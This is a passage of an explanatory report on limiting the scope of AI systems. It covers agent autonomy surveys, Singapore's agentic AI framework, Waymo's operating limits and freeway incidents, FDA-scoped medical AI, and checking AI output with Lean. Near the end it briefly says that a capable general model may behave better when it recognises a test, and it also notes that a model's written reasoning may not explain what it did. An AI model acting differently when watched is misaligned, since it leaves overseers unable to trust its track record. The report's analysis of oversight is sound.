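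When Pan and colleagues added prototypes, research systems and retired agents to the survey's sample, the agents typically ran for more steps before a person intervened. They take this as a sign that teams reduce agents' autonomy as they approach deployment. This is plausible, and the interviewed teams described doing so deliberately. But the researchers didn't follow the same agents over time, and the unfinished prototypes weren't necessarily failed projects.

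The productivity figure is even weaker evidence, because it records why people built an agent, not what they gained. Only 39% of the respondents who answered a question about comparisons had compared their agent with existing software or human workers. The survey also did not measure how much harm the limits prevented. A company may have avoided serious incidents because of its limits, the quality of its model or luck.

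The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, because the researchers found respondents through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. On that reading, the study is good evidence that companies can build agents they consider worth running within tight limits, but weak evidence about how safe those agents are.

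### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government gives companies much the same advice. In May 2026 it issued version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA recommends setting an agent's limits at the design stage. It also warns that some tasks don't suit agents, and that ordinary software with fixed rules may do them better.

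IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, like the cap in the retailer's payment software, over instructions in a prompt. If the agent must follow a procedure, for instance, the company should build the sequence into the workflow. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed both restricted the agent's tools and instructed the model. IMDA accepts that fixed rules don't work for everything. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms for a rule to describe, so another model may be better at detecting it.

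The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a business automation company that replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
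|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Find the cause and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes | Nothing |

The agent acts on Tier 1 requests without an engineer seeing them first. A reviewer audits a selection of these requests biweekly, reading the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. Dayos considers this enough because every Tier 1 action is reversible.

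That may be too optimistic. An administrator can cancel a wrongly granted password reset but can't take back data an impostor copied in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm the reset wouldn't help, because the impostor who requested it would also be the one confirming it. The audit is also limited, since IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

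The agent also sorts incoming requests, so it could mistake a Tier 3 request for Tier 1. This error can't lead to a software release if Dayos has given the agent no tool for releasing software, but it can if the tier exists only in the agent's instructions. This illustrates why IMDA prefers limits in software.

According to the case study, the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the study gives no error rate. Like the teams in the interviews, Dayos regards some of its limits as temporary and will reconsider whether to automate some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

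### Reviewers who approve everything

Most of these arrangements depend on a person noticing when the agent is wrong. IMDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially if it has done well in the past. A better agent can make this problem worse, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. Frequent requests for approval also cause alert fatigue, which can lead to the rubber-stamp approvals that AWS warns about.

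IMDA also says continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It therefore recommends asking a person for approval only at important points, such as before an irreversible action or when an agent does something unusual. The request should be short and make the risk clear. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by measuring how long they take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes few errors. Suppose one agent is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewer catches every error, while another is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches a tenth of the errors. Both reviewers reject 1% of proposals, but the second lets through wrong actions in 9% of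 cases.

A company could tell these reviewers apart by planting errors and counting how many each one catches, as Srivastava recommends for other controls. For example, the retailer could insert a few obviously fraudulent refund requests each week, with the payments disabled.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second model as a judge to reduce reviewers' work. The judge rates its confidence in each answer, and the system sends low-confidence answers to experts. The experts also see a random sample of the high-confidence answers. Without this sample, they would never see cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

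Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how much autonomy users give an agent when they are free to choose. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

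Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. It argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but IMDA reaches a similar one.

The interruptions are only partial evidence of careful supervision. Users made about 32% of them to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares also hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or supply such information in about 3% of turns. The data don't show how many errors they missed. Anthropic points out that programmers can test code before releasing it, which makes supervision easier than in many other fields. Watching and stepping in would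 suit the refund agent less well, because it may have already sent the money before an employee interrupts it.

### Success by type of task

Agents inside AI companies often have much more freedom than the ones in the interviews, and their results vary widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

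Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives another breakdown, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

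A company that knew only the overall average would trust its agents too little with monitoring and too much with code, so these figures support setting scope by type of task. They may also help explain why read-only agents are popular, since monitoring probably consists mostly of reading, although OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for the difference.

The increase since March is harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) repeats the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If agents always succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 22% to 60% raises the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Models did get better during 2026, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But people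 who learn what an agent does well and delegate accordingly are also informally setting its scope.

Tasks counted as successful can also involve a lot of human work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an earlier set of OpenAI figures counted some tasks as successful even though a person had stepped in, including more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar adds that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The time people spend finding these mistakes is part of the work of using an agent, but a success rate doesn't include it.

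### Growth in autonomy since 2025

Pan and colleagues finished gathering their data in November 2025, and agents have since gained tools and independence. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Some let an agent read or analyse information, while others let it act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of tool use. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

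These tools make an agent's action-space much harder to describe. A tool that sends refunds can have a cap, but an agent with a browser can do almost anything its user could do on a website. Stein measured use by counting downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever used the tool. The study also covers only agents' action-space, not their autonomy.

The best data on autonomy come from Anthropic, and they show growth mainly among the heaviest users. The median turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

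The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the growth came partly from users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work, and not only from better models. If so, part of the growth is scope creep, because people gave the agent more freedom as they got used to it, which is also how automation bias develops.

Anthropic calls the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, in tests where failure had no real consequences. A business that can't accept failure half the time has good reason to keep the agent on shorter tasks. Some of the overhang is therefore the safety margin that the teams in Pan and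 colleagues' study deliberately maintain.

More recent figures from OpenAI show how quickly the work to supervise can grow. Infobae reports that in October 2026 each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who did nothing but watch could spend only about ten minutes on each hour of agent work. This supports IMDA's claim that people cannot continuously review everything, at least for the most intensive users.

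Most agents probably still work under some restriction. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the 73% figure is probably too high. But customers may also check the work later in ways Anthropic can't see.

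Nearly half of these calls were for software engineering, so they are less informative about fields where mistakes are harder to find. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewers could be asked to approve only those, provided that the system can recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

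## Operating records of driverless taxis and medical AI

Few companies that run AI agents publish how often the agents cause harm. Harms from driverless taxis and medical AI are better documented, because regulators license many of these systems for a limited scope and researchers can count crashes or missed diagnoses. The records cover several years, long enough to include systems whose scope turned out to be too wide.

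### How Waymo widened its scope

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The service started small in each city. In San Francisco, its cars covered 70,000 miles without a driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

In California, the company needs permission from two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees the passenger service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) recounts that the commission admitted the company to four programmes in turn, starting with a pilot in July 2019 and ending with driverless deployment in August 2023. The letter also sets out the operational design domain that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025:

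| Dimension | What the DMV allows |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Large parts of Northern and Southern California |

Only the area had changed since the previous approval in March 2025. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the old area as the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and mainly the city of Los Angeles. The new area covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border.

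The permit is so broad that Waymo itself sets most of the practical limits. The company may restrict its cars further by place, time or weather, and it says it completes a validation process before driving without a human in any new area. The March 2025 permit covered freeways, but Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November, and then only to some customers. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* describes an early ride in which the car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and never went above 65 miles per hour.

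One drawback of this caution is that a company can widen a scope it set itself without a new decision by the regulator. The DMV approved freeways months before Waymo moved onto them, with little record of driverless freeway trips with passengers to judge.

### What the car does outside its limits

Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", which can mean pulling over somewhere safe, when they meet conditions outside their operating limits. If a trained driver is on board, the system also alerts the driver, who may take over. In confusing situations within the operating limits, the car can request information from a person at a remote centre. These are all forms of abstention. Waymo partly credits remote assistance for its ability to expand safely.

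Stopping can cause harm. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but dozens stopped at once for the same reason could block an ambulance.

Officials can also shrink the permitted area for a few hours. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that let local emergency officials send companies a temporary "do not enter" zone. Cars already inside must leave, and the state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply.

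The car's own fallback did not reliably handle floods. Waymo's permit covers all rain, but the company disclosed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo did not have a final fix, so it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

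### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
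| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 1,020 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 180. The company's researchers built the comparison in four steps:

1. They counted Waymo's crashes from the reports that driverless car companies must send to NHTSA. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault.
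2. They took human crashes from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
3. They raised the human injury figure, because a national study estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.

The third step is open to suspicion because it raises the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's rate is also 82% lower in the airbag comparison, which uses no such correction, so the correction can't explain most of the result.

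Waymo's safety advantage varies by place and type of crash. It had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A carefully driven car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it offers the data for download, anyone can check the crash reports, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The company acknowledges that the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day and that the cities in it have little snow. The comparison also doesn't support firm conclusions about deaths alone, even though Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed in a test with no deaths.

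### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes, they removed Waymo crashes so minor that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported them, instead of raising the human crash figure.

Researchers collected 1,692 federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. After they excluded incidents that happened on private land, involved a human driver at the controls or weren't really crashes, 736 remained. For each one, at least two of three researchers had to agree on whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

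Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years would have had about 203 over that distance. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reports didn't make clear whether anyone was hurt in seven of the 64 crashes. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 72% lower.

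Teoh and colleagues also explain the weaker result for rear-end crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones.

Two teams that handled the main difficulty differently therefore got nearly the same figure for injuries. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets, but there are several qualifications:

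- Both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because the United States has no national requirement to report them.
- About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving.
- Beating an average that includes drunk drivers doesn't by itself make a car "safe", as Teoh and colleagues point out.
- In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, although this figure comes from only two crashes.

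The result also can't be applied to driverless taxis in general. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Uber had already ended its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had ended its own after a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The largest surviving fleet is therefore likely to be one of the better ones.

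Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars have driven only on city roads the company mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Both comparisons exclude freeways, where the company had its most serious trouble in 2026.

### Construction zones on freeways

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo began offering freeway rides to some customers |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones |
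| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| June | Waymo recalled 3,871 cars |
| July | Freeway driving resumed |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic |
| 11 November | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |
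| 19 November | Waymo filed two more recalls |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also filed, details the spring incidents and gives two possible reasons for the behaviour in May. The car may not have recognised the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better sensor could help with the first problem, but it wouldn't help a car that saw the cones and judged the closed lane safer.

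The number of cars involved is also worrying. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, whereas if one human driver missed the cones, most others would still notice them. Fleet failures can therefore come in clusters, which makes averages less reassuring and violates the rule of three's assumption that errors are independent.

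The DMV's written limits did not prevent this, because they allowed freeways and did not exclude construction zones. Nobody could have foreseen it from Waymo's good record either, because that record came from city streets. Waymo learned which conditions its cars couldn't handle by letting them drive in those conditions.

The DMV says the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions taken after the May incidents. A fix for how the cars respond to school buses may also have failed. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. NHTSA is now examining whether the recall's software update worked, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review came after the update.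 When a company fixes a fault and then restores the full scope, it is testing the fix on the public.

According to Waymo, the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Three entries without a collision are weak evidence that the danger was low. If each had a 50% chance of causing a collision, all three would still have ended without one one time in eight. The DMV still called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" because people and heavy equipment work in these zones.

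### Continued service on city streets

California's freeway ban affected only part of Waymo's driverless service. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas and offered freeway rides in five of them. Customers in all 15 could still travel on ordinary streets. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone.

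The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

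Losing freeways still matters to the business. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says the pause will probably affect routes, ride length and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. But a regulator that can remove freeways alone has a milder option than shutting down the company, and may be willing to use it sooner. Bounded deployment is easier to enforce when someone can switch off parts of the scope separately.

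Freeways are easy to exclude from a driverless taxi's service area because they are on the map, but other hazards can turn up anywhere. One of Waymo's two November recalls concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The company finished updating the software on 6 November. It was still working on a remedy for the other recall, which concerns closed freeway lanes. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

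A driverless taxi company can't draw a useful service area that excludes police officers or school buses. For hazards like these, it has to improve the car, keep a person available to help, or accept the risk. The resolve-first position is therefore relevant even to a bounded service, because some limitations have to be solved before the service can include ordinary streets.

### Approval for an intended use

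A company that wants to sell an AI diagnostic device in the United States generally applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a particular intended use, which sets the device's scope. The application states what the device detects, in which patients, and who uses the result. The evidence has to support that use, so approval for finding broken wrists doesn't show that the same software can find lung cancer.

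The approval also applies to a particular version. The maker normally needs a new FDA decision to make a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. Because AI developers often want to retrain a model every few months, Congress allowed makers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks makers to use the plan to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

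For example, the maker of an eye test might plan to support a second camera. The plan could require the updated software to find at least 85% of diseased eyes in a new set of photographs from that camera. The maker can sell a version that passes, but needs to submit a new application for one marketed as also detecting glaucoma, a different disease.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, an eye test called IDx-DR. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. Its result shows staff at a doctor's office whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and no specialist has to interpret the photographs first. The FDA limited the test to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

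*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care clinics, where staff without experience in eye photography took the pictures after brief training. For comparison, experts at a separate centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The system detected 87% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It gave a result for 96% of the patients whose images the experts could grade.

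Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates, the system would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13, and would also refer about 80 healthy people. An unnecessary visit to an eye doctor is a modest burden. A missed case is more serious, but a negative result comes with an instruction to return in a year, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for a second test to be useful. These errors are common by engineering standards, but many are recoverable because the system is used for a narrow purpose.

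### A randomised trial of breast screening

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial, compared what happened to patients with and without AI, whereas the eye trial measured whether the answers were right. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

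Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The table combines those results with detection figures the trial team published a year earlier.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
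| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| X-ray readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The main result is in the second row, the rate of cancers that appeared between two screenings. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The first screening may have missed the cancers that appeared later, and their discovery doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate wasn't more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

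This randomised trial is about the best evidence available for a bounded AI system, because randomisation makes it unlikely that one group had healthier women. The trial covered one AI product in one country's screening programme, with experienced radiologists reading every examination. Its results therefore apply to the software and radiologists together, not to the software alone. A hospital that let the software clear low-risk X-rays without a radiologist would be using it beyond the scope of the trial.

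### The sepsis model

A fixed task alone doesn't make a system reliable. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its scope looked narrow because it calculated a risk score for one condition from patients' records. Epic had not obtained FDA authorisation for the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

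At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis. It also raised alerts on 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had good reason to stop paying attention to the alerts.

The eye test was tried in the kind of clinic that would use it, while many hospitals adopted the sepsis model based on performance figures from elsewhere. Because hospitals differ in their patients, how they record data and even how they define sepsis, "predict sepsis in hospital patients" is a wider scope than it sounds. Before anyone acted on the model's alerts, each hospital could have run it silently for a few months and compared the alerts with what happened to the patients.

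### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a more experimental pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

After the patient confirms that they are in Utah, the system reviews their prescription history and asks medical questions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug, but it can't start a new treatment or change an existing one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the original list covered 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The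 system passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

The plan was for doctors to check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI would handle that class alone. If those 250 renewals contained no dangerous errors, the rule of three would put the rate of such errors in that class below about 1.2%. But a class can contain many drugs, and doctors would have checked only about five renewals of a drug that made up 2% of the total.

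TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results of the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages come to:

| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory test | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Considered this too cautious | 87 |

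Without the doctors, 65 patients in every 1,000 would have received a renewal that a doctor wasn't yet ready to approve. Many of these renewals might have been harmless, since a doctor can want another test even when the drug is right. The result is still much less impressive than the 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans that Doctronic reported to regulators, though that figure came from the company's own comparison of 500 urgent care cases, which are a different task.

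The Utah results also have weaknesses. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state's AI office has started an independent review. When the article appeared, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviews every recommendation. The company also sends the state monthly data under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

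The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs. The health policy researcher Michelle Mello warned of scope creep, because a vendor may be able to change an accepted tool significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. By November, the state had removed two drugs from the list but kept the pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The authorities similarly narrowed Waymo's scope on freeways without ending its service.

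Utah has also approved wider uses of medical AI. Since October, an app from Nolla Health has been allowed to write new prescriptions for acne, but only for eight creams and other skin treatments. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 in weekly checks afterwards. After that, a doctor will review at least 10% each month. This time the company met the licensing board first, and the board chose the doctor who oversees the reviews.

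The last stage will be slow to catch rare errors. If the app writes 200 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a doctor who checks 20 of them has only about an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one that month. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be harder to defend for heart medicines.

Another new pilot comes closer to that risk. August AI's system will authorise refills for stable adults with long-term conditions, after checking for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs of suicidal thoughts. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that professionals must at first review each refill before it reaches the patient, and that in later phases they will review refills afterwards instead. According to HealthDay, the company needs written approval before it reduces human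 oversight. This requirement prevents the scope from widening just because the system has handled a certain number of cases.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

The retailer could copy several of these arrangements for its refund agent. An employee could review the first 250 requests of each kind, with gifts and damaged goods counted separately, and the retailer could withdraw the agent's authority over gifts only. Before a supplier updates the model, the retailer could write down which tests the new version must pass, as a device maker does in a change control plan. It could also run the agent in each new country without acting on its decisions, and compare them with those of local staff.

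Some of this will be harder for a general-purpose model. An eye test produces one of a few results, and its maker can say in advance what a retrained version should do better. A supplier's update to a language model may change how it handles arithmetic, sarcasm and forged receipts at once, and a retailer using the model may not know what to retest.

The agent's errors are also harder to count than those of driverless taxis or medical AI. A crash causes damage and must legally be reported, and a missed breast cancer usually appears later, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refused may shop elsewhere without complaining. The retailer would see the overpayments in its accounts but few of the unfair refusals, so its error figures could look best when the agent is too strict. To count the unfair refusals, it would have to pay people to re-examine a random sample.

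The largest difference between these systems and capable general models concerns misalignment. No one suspects that Waymo's cars or mammography programs perform well in order to gain freeway access or more independence, so their past records are good evidence about similar future cases. A capable general model may behave better when it recognises a test, so 250 correct decisions during the review stage would be weaker evidence of what it will do once its decisions are no longer reviewed.

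## Results that are checked before use

Operators need to predict how a system will behave only if they plan to use its results unchecked. They can instead let a general system work freely and accept only results that pass a check, as the permission layer does for payments. This can work even if the system is misaligned, provided that the check is sound and the system can't do harm before the check happens.

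Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. This check is just as reliable whether the numbers came from an expert, a lucky guess or a fraudster.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A theorem goes through four stages:

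1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
2. A person or an AI model looks for a proof, often with the help of "tactics", which are programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean turns the result into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

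A proof term in Lean might combine a proof that n is even with a proof that every even number has an even square. Lean's kernel accepts the conclusion that n² is even only if it follows from these two proofs. As Lean's manual explains, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass. For the same reason, a model that hallucinates a step can't make a false theorem pass either.

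Mathematicians therefore have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. They also avoid the difficulty of verifying the model itself, because the kernel checks only the finished proof, not everything the model might do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

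The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean, which would take almost 48 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. Alpöge could not vouch for every part either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he published the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces, gives four reasons for their confidence:

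- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
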